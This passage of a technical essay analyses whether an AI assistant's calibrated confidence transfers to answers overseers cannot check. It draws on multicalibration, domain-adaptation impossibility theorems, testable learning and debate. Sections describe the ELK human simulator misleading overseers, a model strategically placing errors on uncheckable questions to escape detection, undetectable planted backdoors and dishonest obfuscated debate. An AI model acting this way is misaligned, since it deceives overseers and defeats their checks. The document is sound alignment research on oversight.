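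Kim and colleagues use the word "multicalibration", but they note in a footnote that their definition is the weaker variant others often call multiaccuracy, which is enough for the main result. The laboratory therefore doesn't need to test each confidence level separately if it only wants the average. In a trial on US health surveys, one predictor of this kind estimated mortality about as well as reweighting, or better.

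The guarantee depends on the paper's *ignorability* assumption, which is covariate shift without concept shift. For the laboratory, this means that a long answer nobody could check must be exactly as likely to be right as one that staff did check.

Whether the assumption is believable depends on why the answer went unchecked. If the laboratory ran out of money and left a random selection unchecked, the assumption holds. If staff gave up on an answer because they could not follow the reasoning, the assumption is doubtful, since the assistant may make most of its mistakes where its reasoning is hard to follow. The 90/10 mix supposedly arises because hard questions take more words, so the long answers in the target may also be harder than the long answers in the source, and 70% would then be too optimistic. Adding a measure of difficulty to X would fix this if staff have checked enough answers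 of similar difficulty.

### Density ratios outside the test class

In the earlier case, all 150 wrong long answers relied on one faulty handbook. Suppose the laboratory does record which handbook the assistant used, but has tested only for length. The assistant relied on the faulty handbook for 30% of the long answers in the source and 60% of the uncheckable long answers.

| Kind of answer | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio | Correct |
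|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, faulty handbook | 15% | 54% | 3.6 | 0% |
| Long, other | 35% | 36% | 1.03 | 100% |
| Short | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 90% |

Only 45% of the target answers are now correct, while the predictor still gives an average of 0.72. Ignorability holds, because the records contain everything that matters. The error of 0.27 arises because no function of length alone can reproduce the three density ratios. Reweighting by length would produce the same large error, so the predictor is still exactly as good as its competitor.

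Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, give a more general error bound for this situation. Applied to probabilities, it takes the form

target error ≤ (error of reweighting with w̃) + ‖w − w̃‖ + α,

where w̃ is an approximate density ratio in the test class and ‖w − w̃‖ is its root-mean-square distance from the true one, measured over the source. A longer version of the bound allows w̃ to lie outside the class, as long as some function in the class is roughly proportional to it. The theorem also covers other kinds of prediction, such as quantiles.

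The middle term, for misspecification, can be large. In the handbook example, with w̃ based on length, the reweighting error is 0.27 and the root-mean-square distance is 0.83, so the bound exceeds 1, the largest error possible. For bounded predictions like these, Ye and Li also allow the average absolute distance, which lowers the bound to 0.81. The simpler bound α + Δ gives 0.54, or 0.39 with the best choice of weights. All of these are well above the actual error of 0.27 because they allow for the worst case, in which the confidence is as wrong as possible wherever the density ratio is inaccurate.

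The overseer can detect this problem in advance because density ratios depend only on descriptions. She can compare the unlabelled target answers with the source answers and notice that use of the handbook has doubled among the long ones. If she then adds the handbook to the test class, the source labels are enough to lower the confidence on those answers to zero. She cannot check whether ignorability holds by comparing descriptions, because it concerns the missing labels.

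Her choice of test class matters in experiments too. Kim and colleagues took 31,319 interviews from online opt-in polls as a source and 20,000 from high-quality surveys as a reference, and estimated how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm elections. They fitted a propensity score between the two groups and exaggerated it by raising its odds to higher and higher powers. The error of the unadjusted source average grew in proportion to the exponent. Reweighted estimates stayed nearly unbiased but varied widely between samples. The error stayed low for a predictor corrected with ridge regression, a form of linear model. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had also generated the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic model had.

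In Ye and Li's simulations, by contrast, corrections with trees reduced bias much more than corrections with linear functions or constants. The simulations tested predictors on subgroups and weightings defined by nonlinear terms or interactions between variables. Ye and Li suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the coming shift. The voting experiment counts against any universal default, since in each case the successful method was the one whose functions could approximate the shift.

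### Rare kinds of answer

The bound weakens as the density ratio grows, even when the test class contains the exact ratio. In the table, long answers always make up 90% of the target, and the bias in each group test is at most 0.01. Only the share of long answers among the checked answers varies.

| Long answers in source | Ratio for long answers | Ratio for short answers | Largest possible target error |
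|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the last row the guarantee is almost worthless, because a group that makes up 1% of the checked answers can be wrong every time without exceeding the tolerance. Ye and Li state the general rule that if a non-negative test function h describes how the target differs from the source, the error is at most α/E_source[h]. When h picks out a single group, E_source[h] is that group's share of the source, so halving the share doubles the bound.

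Their algorithm divides each violation by the root-mean-square size of the test function, which makes the test stricter for rare groups. The resulting bound grows with the root-mean-square size of the density ratio instead of its maximum, so the factor in the last row is 9 instead of 90. The stricter test is harder to pass, so the laboratory still needs more labels because long answers are rare.

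How many answers a laboratory must check depends on how it selects them. Estimating the success rate of long answers to within two percentage points takes about 2,000 checked long answers, however common long answers are. If they make up 1% of the source and staff check at random, staff must check about 200,000 answers to get 2,000 long ones. If staff select only long answers, 2,000 checks are enough. A laboratory that knows roughly which questions it will later be unable to check can therefore concentrate its checking on the most similar questions it can check now.

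*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either a fixed upper limit on the density ratio or exact knowledge of it. Ye and Li's simulations limit the raw weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they provide no evidence about shifts as large as the one in the last row.

### From a correct average to correct confidence levels

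A predictor can have the right average on the target and still be miscalibrated there. For example, a second assistant might state 0.8 on half of its long answers and half of its short ones, and 0.6 on the rest.

| Stated confidence | Long answers correct | Short answers correct | Source, 50% long | Target, 90% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 68% |

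This assistant is perfectly calibrated on the source. It is also multiaccurate, because both long and short answers have an average confidence of 70% and are right 70% of the time. On the target, its average confidence still matches its accuracy. But its confidence levels are almost useless for telling which answers are more reliable, since answers at 0.8 are right only four percentage points more often than answers at 0.6. An overseer who accepts every answer at 0.8 expects an error rate of 20% but gets one of 28%.

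Ye and Li give the condition that prevents this. For any test function c, the identity becomes

E_target[c(X)(Y − p(X))] = E_source[w(X)c(X)(Y − p(X))].

The predictor passes the test c on the target only if it passes the test w·c on the source. Ye and Li therefore require the source test class to contain the product of every candidate density ratio with every test that should hold on the target. The predictor is then multicalibrated on the target with tolerance α plus a misspecification term, which is zero if the true density ratio is among the candidates. For calibration at level v, c picks out the answers with p(X) = v. The second assistant fails on the product of "long" and "stated at 0.8", where its bias on the source is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.025.

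After correction, the first assistant stays calibrated on any mix of long and short answers, because it gives 0.7 only to long answers and 0.9 only to short ones.

Using products as tests makes the test class much larger. Combining 100 density ratios with 1,000 groups and ten confidence levels, for example, gives a million tests. The number of checked answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so computing time is likely to be the greater burden.

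Calibrated multiaccuracy would not be enough here, because the second assistant has this property on the source and its confidence levels are still miscalibrated on the target. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) does describe a growing list of other tasks for which the property can replace multicalibration.

A calibrated predictor may still be uninformative. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) also bound the predictor's error, under two conditions on the class of test functions. The class must be closed under multiplication by density ratios. It must also be rich enough that, wherever the true probabilities beat a constant prediction by a margin γ on a sizeable set of inputs, some function in the class does so too. A multicalibrated predictor's squared error is then within 3γ of the best possible on every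 target that the density ratios cover.

The theorem requires the average squared violation on the source to be at most γ⁶/(256m²), where m is the number of confidence levels. To come within 0.03 of the best squared error with ten levels, this bound must be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. No laboratory could confirm such a small violation with a realistic number of checked answers, so the result shows what is possible in principle but doesn't give the overseer a usable error bar.

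### When the same description has a different chance of being right

Now suppose the facts are the same, but nobody recorded which handbook the assistant used. The laboratory sees only that an answer is long, and the chance that a long answer is correct falls from 70% in the source to 40% in the target. Leaving out this one variable turns the covariate shift into a concept shift, so no density ratio based on X can connect the source to the target.

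Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to such cases with *joint grouping functions*, which weight each case by its description and outcome together. The relevant ratio is the frequency of a combination of description and outcome in the target divided by its frequency in the source. It is 0.54/0.15 = 3.6 for long, wrong answers and 0.36/0.35 = 1.03 for long, correct ones. With this joint ratio h(X, Y), the identity E_target[Y − p(X)] = E_source[h(X, Y)(Y − p(X))] holds without ignorability.

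Their theorem requires a test class that contains the joint ratio of every target considered. If the average squared violation on the source is at most α, then no relabelling of the confidence levels can lower the squared error on any of those targets by more than 2√α. By Roth's recalibration result, the best relabelling lowers the error by exactly the average squared calibration gap, so that gap is also at most 2√α on each target. For the theorem to guarantee a typical gap of at most ten percentage points on a target, the typical violation on the source must be at most half a percentage point.

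With ordinary groups, some predictor always passes every test, since the true probabilities do, but with joint groups there may be no such predictor. In the extreme case that Wu and colleagues give, h(x, y) = y, a predictor would have to forecast every outcome exactly. In the less extreme handbook case, the laboratory knows only the length of each answer. Long answers would need a confidence of 0.7 to be calibrated in the source and 0.4 in the target, so no predictor based on length can be calibrated in both.

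When a solution exists, it may ignore useful information. If the success rate of long answers varies between departments but the success rate for each topic does not, the predictor can be calibrated in every department by using only the topic, though it loses some accuracy on the source. Wu and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to this kind of *invariance*, in which one rule for turning features into predictions is close to the best such rule in every environment.

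An overseer must still choose the joint groups, which is harder than choosing ordinary ones. She can estimate w(x) from unlabelled questions, but to calculate the figure of 3.6 for long, wrong answers, she would have to know what fraction of the answers nobody can check are wrong, which is what she was trying to find out.

Wu and colleagues replace that knowledge with assumptions. When labelled data come from several known environments, such as departments or regions, they estimate how likely each combination of description and outcome is to come from each environment, and use those estimates to build the groups. The guarantee then extends to targets whose joint ratio is a weighted sum of the known ones. When there are no environment labels, they assume that a hidden minority group contains more of the cases on which an initial model does badly, and weight each case by that model's squared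 error. A long answer at 0.7 then gets a weight of 0.49 if it is wrong and 0.09 if it is correct. This weighting would help in the handbook case, where wrong answers become more common, but it would mislead if the uncheckable answers differed in another way.

Tests on real data suggest that such assumptions recover part of the lost accuracy. For predicting incomes in occupations absent from the training data, the method reduced the typical error from 0.487 to 0.428, while a model trained on labels from the target reached 0.332. For estimating poverty from satellite images of new countries, the method raised the correlation with the truth only from 0.48 to 0.50, well within the margin of error, while training on the target gave 0.71. The researchers had labels for all of these targets and could use them to score the results afterwards.

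### Which kind of trust the theorems support

The theorems best support the claim that an average over many tasks is correct. Universal adaptability and Ye and Li's error bound both concern this average, and they require only multiaccuracy, ignorability and a density ratio that the test class can approximate. An overseer with good reason to accept ignorability can use these results to plan how much work to redo.

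Reliable confidence levels require Ye and Li's stronger condition, that the test class contain the products of density ratios and confidence levels. If the chance of a correct answer for a given description differs between the checkable tasks and the target tasks, the overseer needs Wu and colleagues' joint groups and some knowledge of how outcomes differ in the target tasks.

For *trust in one particular answer*, the nearest result comes from Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*. They bound the average squared distance on the target between the stated confidence p(x) and the true chance r(x). Under covariate shift,

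E_target[(p(X) − r(X))²] = E_source[w(X)(p(X) − r(X))(p(X) − Y)],

so a predictor achieves a small distance by passing one more test on the source. Since r is unknown, Deng and colleagues test the predictor against a whole family of candidate rules that they hope contains a good approximation to r.

That hope has to be very nearly fulfilled. Suppose the best candidate is off by only one percentage point everywhere, the family of density ratios contains the true one, and all propensity scores are above 0.3. The theorem then guarantees only that the average squared distance is at most about 0.07 plus the tolerance α. Even without α, that corresponds to a typical error of 26 percentage points. If the average squared distance were 0.01, a quarter of the answers could still have a confidence 20 points from their true chance of being correct, and the overseer could not tell which ones.

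## Proofs that labelled data alone cannot settle the matter

Universal adaptability and the related theorems assume overlap and covariate shift. A short argument shows that neither checking more answers nor finding a better algorithm would let the laboratory do without these conditions.

### Two worlds with the same checked answers

Suppose the next batch includes questions about ten-year weathering, and staff have never checked answers to such questions. The assistant gets 70% of them right in a good world and 10% in a bad one. The worlds are otherwise identical, so staff who check short and long answers find success rates of 90% and 70%, respectively, in both worlds, however many they check.

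Any method of assigning confidence has only the checked answers and the unlabelled questions to work with. These look the same in both worlds, so the method gives the weathering answers the same confidence q in both. Its errors in the two worlds add up to

|0.7 − q| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.6,

which means that it is off by at least 0.3 in one of them. The safest choice is 0.4, which is off by 0.3 in both. Choosing q at random does not help, because the inequality also holds for the average of q.

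Multicalibration does not limit q. A group with no members in the source contributes zero to every average in the definition, so a predictor can pass any number of group tests with a tolerance of zero and still give weathering answers any confidence.

The same argument works for a familiar kind of answer. Suppose there are no weathering questions, and 90% of the uncheckable answers are long. In the good world, long answers are right 70% of the time whether or not staff can check them. In the bad world, they are right 70% of the time when checkable but only 40% when not, perhaps because staff give up on answers with tangled reasoning.

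| Unchecked answers | Correct in good world | Correct in bad world | Safest estimate | Error of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathering | 70% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Long | 70% | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Whole batch, 90% long | 72% | 45% | 58.5% | 13.5 points |

The corrected predictor estimates 72% for the whole batch in either world, which can lead to bad decisions. If the loss is two units for using a wrong answer and one for discarding an answer, the average loss from using a long answer is 0.6 units in the good world and 1.2 in the bad one. The laboratory should therefore use the long answers in the good world and discard them in the bad one, but it cannot tell from the checked answers which world it is in.

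The weathering questions at least give a warning, since anyone can see from the questions that they are new. The long answers give none.

The head of the laboratory might reasonably think the good world is more likely. If she puts its probability at 80%, her best confidence for weathering answers is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. But the 80% comes from her background knowledge. The checked answers are equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule a million more of them would leave her at 80%. Checked answers could change that probability only if she already believed that success rates on different tasks tend to be correlated.

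### Lower bounds for domain adaptation

Machine learning researchers call this problem *domain adaptation*. A learner gets labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target, and has to predict the target labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned the two-worlds argument into theorems about three common assumptions:

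- *Similar inputs*: the source and target look alike to the rules that the learner chooses among. More exactly, any set of inputs on which two of those rules disagree is about equally common in both.
- *A good joint rule*: one of those rules does well on both source and target. The smallest possible sum of a rule's two error rates is called λ, so this means that λ is small.
- *Covariate shift*, as in the earlier theorems.

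Similar inputs and a good joint rule are together enough for learning. If covariate shift holds but only one of these conditions is met, then for every learner and sample size there is a case in which the learner's target error is at least one half, with probability at least one half. The proof constructs two labellings of the target that the learner cannot tell apart, and the learner's errors on them always add up to 1.

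Covariate shift is a surprisingly weak assumption, as one of the paper's examples shows when adapted to checked and uncheckable answers. Suppose checked answers all have an odd number of words and uncheckable answers an even number, over the same range of lengths. The checked answers are all correct in both of two possible worlds, but the uncheckable answers are all correct in one world and all wrong in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no exact word count occurs in both the checked (source) and uncheckable (target) answers. The inputs also look similar, because a rule that accepts answers below some length cannot separate odd lengths from even ones.

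The example is artificial, but real descriptions rarely repeat either. If X includes the full text of each question, almost no question appears in both samples, so assuming that identical questions have identical success rates rules out very little. Ben-David and colleagues make this point about any domain much larger than the samples. If X is only the length of the answer, the assumption becomes that answers of equal length have equal success rates, which is strong enough to be useful but may well be false. Each detail the overseer adds to the description therefore makes covariate shift more believable but less informative.

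Reweighting the checked answers to resemble the target can also increase error on the target. In one of the paper's examples, reweighting reduces the target error of the learner's chosen rule from 100% to nearly zero. In another, with the same source and unlabelled target data but reversed target labels, reweighting raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

Overlap does not remove the difficulty. If overlap and covariate shift both hold, enough checked answers would eventually reveal the success rate for every description, but "enough" may be far too many. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible descriptions grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact bound. To keep the target error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ,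 the combined number of source and target examples must be at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible descriptions. This holds even if no description is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, and even if the learner knows a very simple class of rules, one of which makes no mistakes on the target.

If the laboratory records 40 yes-or-no facts about each answer and sets ε and δ to 0.05, it may need about 940,000 examples. With 80 facts, it may need about a trillion. The number grows with the square root of the number of possible descriptions because, as in the birthday problem, a smaller sample will probably not contain the same description twice. Most of the examples can be unlabelled, and Ben-David and Urner show that the number of labels needed can then drop to what ordinary learning requires.

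*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects that the hard cases behind this kind of bound are hard to learn even without shift, so the bound shows little about shift. The objection is fair for the sample sizes above, but it does not affect the laboratory's two worlds, where learning the source is easy and means estimating two success rates.

In practice, there is no sharp line between tasks that are rarely checked and tasks that are never checked. Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 answers, half of them long, and checks one in ten of the short ones but only one in 1,000 of the long ones. It then has about 5,050 checked answers. Because only 50 of them are long, its estimate of the overall success rate is about as precise as one from 200 answers chosen at random. In *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap*,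 Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025) work out how estimates converge more slowly as the chance of a label shrinks, assuming ignorability. As the chance of checking a long answer approaches zero, the laboratory approaches the position it was in with the weathering questions.

### Assumptions that escape the bounds

Similar inputs and a good joint rule escape the bounds through a classical inequality, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents as

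target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ + a term for sampling error.

Here d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The laboratory can estimate every term on the right except λ, which depends on the missing labels.

Another way around these results is to have a rule that makes almost no mistakes on the source. If covariate shift holds and the largest density ratio is W, the target error is at most W times the source error. W is 1.8 for the batch that is 90% long, so a rule that is wrong on 0.1% of checked answers is wrong on at most 0.18% of unchecked ones. But the laboratory has no such rule. Long answers are right 70% of the time, so any rule based on length alone is wrong on at least 30% of them.

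A third way around these proofs is to assume smoothness, meaning that inputs close together nearly always have the same label. The learner can then give each target input the label of its nearest neighbour in the source. Ben-David gives an error bound for this method, assuming covariate shift and a limit on the density ratio. With m labels and k features, one term of the bound shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(k+1)), so with ten features, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many labels.

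All of these assumptions rule out in advance the possibility that calibration fails to carry over to unchecked tasks. Whether they are believable depends on the assistant and the tasks, and the checked answers cannot settle it.

### Honest reports and imitations of human belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that have information their overseers lack. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera would show after each possible plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, and the overseers want it to report that tampering to them.

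One approach is to add a component, called a reporter, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". The overseers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then rely on it in situations they cannot follow. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* translates what the system knows into human terms.
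- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan, and reports that.

Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when the evidence would fool a person.

In the laboratory, both kinds of reporter might give 0.7 to a long answer that staff can check. When staff cannot follow the reasoning, the direct translator might lower its confidence to 0.4, while the human simulator would stay at 0.7 because staff would still be 70% confident. No calibration test on checkable answers could distinguish the two reporters. The unknown here is which reporter the training has produced, rather than how often the assistant is right, as in the earlier examples.

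Mistakes in the training labels make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a better score for doing so.

Christiano and colleagues then ask whether better data could separate the two. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and record what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An ordinary observer would probably not think of it, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gives the wrong answer and loses points. A reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who considers all 100 weaknesses. It would pass the new training and still fail on tampering that no person could understand. Harder training questions make more tasks checkable, but not all of them.

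These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They do not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they write that it is not obvious which reporter such training would find.

### Errors that a model could place

A capable model might also have some control over where its errors fall. UK AISI points out that learning theory allows a small fraction of failures in its guarantees and treats them as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model could choose strategically where to fail.

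Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence, and 100 of them are wrong. Twenty of the answers are about bridge coatings. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one bridge answer is wrong is about 18%. But an assistant that recognised the bridge questions could get all 20 wrong and make only 80 errors elsewhere. Its 99% confidence would be perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 answers in both cases.

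A separate test on bridge questions would expose the problem if staff knew the answers. An assistant that could tell which answers staff could check would still be able to escape detection by making errors only on questions they could not check. One of the conditions for transfer would then fail. If X records the clues that the assistant uses to recognise uncheckable questions, the source and target do not overlap, because those clues never appear in the source. If X leaves them out, questions with the same description have different success rates in the source and target.

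UK AISI suggests that averaging over many outputs could prevent any single output from doing great harm. This would work better for a research programme that draws on thousands of answers than for a decision about one bridge. Testing is also limited, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can plant behaviour in a model that no efficient test will find.

### Why training might still favour the honest model

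The usual reply is that training is more likely to produce some of the models that fit the data than others. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible, at first sight, that honesty on easy questions would extend to hard ones. The system has already inferred what happened, so translating that inference into an answer may be the most natural way to respond. A human simulator must also infer what a person would conclude.

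A common way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to give each candidate model a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. The two reporters fit perfect training labels equally well, so the data cancel out and the odds in favour of the direct translator are

2^(L_simulator − L_translator).

If the translator's description is 20 bits shorter, the odds are about a million to one in its favour, and they reverse if it is 20 bits longer.

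The reply therefore depends on the honest model being simpler. This is uncertain for a system trained on large amounts of human writing, which may already predict human beliefs well. A human simulator could reuse that ability, adding little complexity. A direct translator needs a way to convert the system's concepts into human ones, which could be complicated if the system represents the world very differently from people.

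The reply also depends on training favouring models with short descriptions. Training may instead favour models that take little compute to run or are easy to reach by small adjustments, and these need not have the shortest descriptions.

Finally, the training labels must be almost free of predictable mistakes. Suppose the direct translator assigns 99% probability to the true answer, but a person gives the wrong label, as the human simulator predicted. That label adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the translator's loss relative to the simulator's. Three such labels would cancel an advantage of nearly 20 bits.

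A related reply is that if the same internal process produces the answers to checkable and uncheckable questions, evidence about one kind of answer is evidence about the other. This assumes that the process does not depend on whether a person could check the answer. That is partly an empirical question, which researchers try to address with experiments on internal representations of truth.

Simplicity rules out some alternatives. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic training to avoid absurd models, such as one that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", but they do not think simplicity is enough to exclude the human simulator in the worst case. Simplicity does not settle the laboratory's problem either. One success rate for all long answers is a simpler hypothesis than two, but if staff left out the answers they found hardest to follow, they have a specific reason to suspect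 two rates.

### Learners that certify or decline

Since no learner can succeed on every target, some researchers allow it to decline. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It must either reject the target or accept it and supply a classifier. Two conditions apply, each with high probability:

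- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the target is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Without the completeness condition, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

One method compares averages in the source and the target. With 40 yes-or-no facts, the learner computes how often each fact, pair, triple and group of four occurs in each, which gives about 102,000 averages to compare. If any differ too much, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a degree-four polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

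This works for classes of rules that have good *sandwiching polynomials*. These are two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, whose average squared gap on the source is small. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so if the learner compares large enough groups, the average squared gap depends only on averages like those it has compared. If these averages match between the source and the target, the gap is also small on the target, and a classifier that does well on the source does well there too.

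The laboratory's learner would reject a batch with many weathering questions, because the share of such questions differs from that in the source. It might also reject a batch in which 90% of the answers are long, even if long answers are just as reliable as before. The completeness condition allows such false alarms whenever the inputs differ from the source.

Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some classes of rules, the time needed to get these guarantees must grow exponentially with the number of features k, while ordinary learning without shift takes time exponential in roughly √k. With 100 features and ignoring constants, the guarantees would take about 10³⁰ steps and ordinary learning about a thousand.

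*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient methods of this kind for neural networks. The methods make no assumptions about the target inputs, but require that the source inputs rarely take extreme values. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time grows polynomially if the source inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For more general networks, it can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer. For such a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units and an error tolerance of 0.05, the bound on running time contains a factor of roughly 2^40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

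These methods are therefore far from working on large language models. An overseer could still use a small network to predict from a description whether the assistant's answer is correct. The certificate would cover this network, as long as the procedure had trained it.

### What the certificate assumes about labels

The learner decides whether to accept or reject without using the target labels. Suppose half of the unchecked answers are long, as in the source. The learner must accept, because the inputs have the same distribution. But if unchecked long answers are right only 40% of the time, overall accuracy is 65% instead of 80%.

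Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan therefore need an assumption about how the source and target labels relate. The simplest version assumes that a single rule from the known class correctly labels every source and target example. With noisy labels, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ plus ε. They also prove that no learner can avoid some dependence on λ. The neural network results also depend on λ and require that the labels not be too extreme, a condition that correct-or-incorrect labels always satisfy.

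Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separates what the overseer can measure from what she cannot. For a given predictor, he proves that

target error ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

Each rule in the class gets a score, which is how often the predictor disagrees with the rule on the target minus the rule's error rate on the source. The *shift multiaccuracy error* is the largest of these scores. Computing it requires no target labels. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it reduces to a version of multiaccuracy.

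Suppose the predictor in the laboratory accepts each long answer with probability 0.7 and each short one with probability 0.9, and the rules can use only length. The rule "accept only short answers" gives the largest difference. The predictor disagrees with this rule on 64% of the target, and the rule is wrong on 40% of the source, so the shift multiaccuracy error is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24.

| | Good world | Bad world |
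|---|---|---|
| Shift multiaccuracy error | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| λ | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Bound on target error | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Actual target error | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The measurable part is the same in both worlds, so the bounds differ only because of λ. Stavropoulos notes that λ cannot generally be estimated without target labels. Although a better algorithm can reduce the 0.24, no algorithm can determine without those labels whether λ is 0.48 or 0.75.

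### Abstaining on individual answers

Rejecting a whole batch because it contains some weathering questions is wasteful. In *PQ learning*, the learner supplies a classifier and a selector that decides whether to use the classifier on each input. The selector may reject at most a fraction ε of source inputs, and at most a fraction ε of target inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. The laboratory's selector could reject only the weathering questions.

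In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that if a method for rejecting whole batches works for every source distribution, it can be turned into one that rejects individual inputs. When the batch method rejects, it has detected a difference between source and target, which the conversion uses to divide the inputs into regions. The process repeats within each region until the batch method accepts the region or nearly all of its inputs come from either the source or the target. The resulting method rejects inputs in the regions that consist almost entirely of target inputs.

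The same equivalence shows that efficient methods need assumptions about the source. Without them, an efficient method for learning even a simple rule, such as classifying inputs by which side of a flat boundary they lie on, would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears for flat-boundary rules if the learner can choose which source inputs to have labelled. This is another reason for the laboratory to choose which answers to check instead of taking them as they come.

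*PQ learning* still needs an assumption about labels, which in its basic form is that the same rule labels both source and target data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) allows noisy labels, but its error bound includes terms for how well a shared rule fits the source data and the target data. If unchecked long answers look like checked ones but fail more often, nothing in their appearance would lead the selector to reject them.

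*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies guarantees for single predictions, which calibration cannot provide. Its learner keeps every rule in a known class that fits all the labelled data, and predicts only where those rules agree. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "answers below a certain length are correct and the rest are wrong". If all checked answers under 400 words were correct and all those over 600 were wrong, the remaining rules agree outside that range, so the learner predicts there and abstains in between.

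If the true rule belongs to the class, every prediction the learner makes is correct on any target distribution. The laboratory's data do not fit this class, because only some long answers are right. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to rules that make some errors on the labelled data, but the guarantee still depends on choosing a class that contains a suitable rule.

If the hypothesis class is broad enough to be safe, the learner may be able to predict very little. When the class contains both the direct translator and the human simulator, the learner has to abstain wherever the two disagree. They disagree on questions where the evidence would fool a person, and those are the questions the overseer most needs help with.

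## Theorems about debate and other oversight protocols

The impossibility proofs apply to a learner who sees the uncheckable questions but learns nothing about their answers. In practice, the head of the laboratory can often learn something about them. She cannot find out this month whether the coating will last ten years, but the assistant's argument that it will may rest on a weathering test, and she can look up how long that test ran. If the assistant claimed 3,000 hours and the test ran for 300, she has evidence about the uncheckable answer that she could not have got by checking other answers.

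An *oversight protocol* is a set of rules for reducing a claim that people cannot check to a smaller one that they can. The best-studied kind is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In its recursive form, one AI system splits its claim into subclaims, and a second system picks the subclaim it considers false. The first system then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program, which narrows to one function, then to one library call, then to the version of the library used in production. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest.

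Splitting each claim into twelve subclaims, three times over, produces 12³ = 1,728 final claims, and the judge checks only one. If the conclusion is false, at least one subclaim is false at every step, so an opponent who recognises false subclaims can pick one at each step until reaching a final claim that the judge rejects.

The first theorems assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and the honest side might have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) introduced protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many. But in those protocols the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Recursion avoids writing out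 the whole argument but creates a different problem.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number has factors, but no known method can find factors of that size in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. She has to guess, and then guess again when her opponent splits the chosen interval into ten more. If only one claim is false at each step, her chance of having guessed right every time is one in 1,000 after three steps, and the debate needs about 300 steps.

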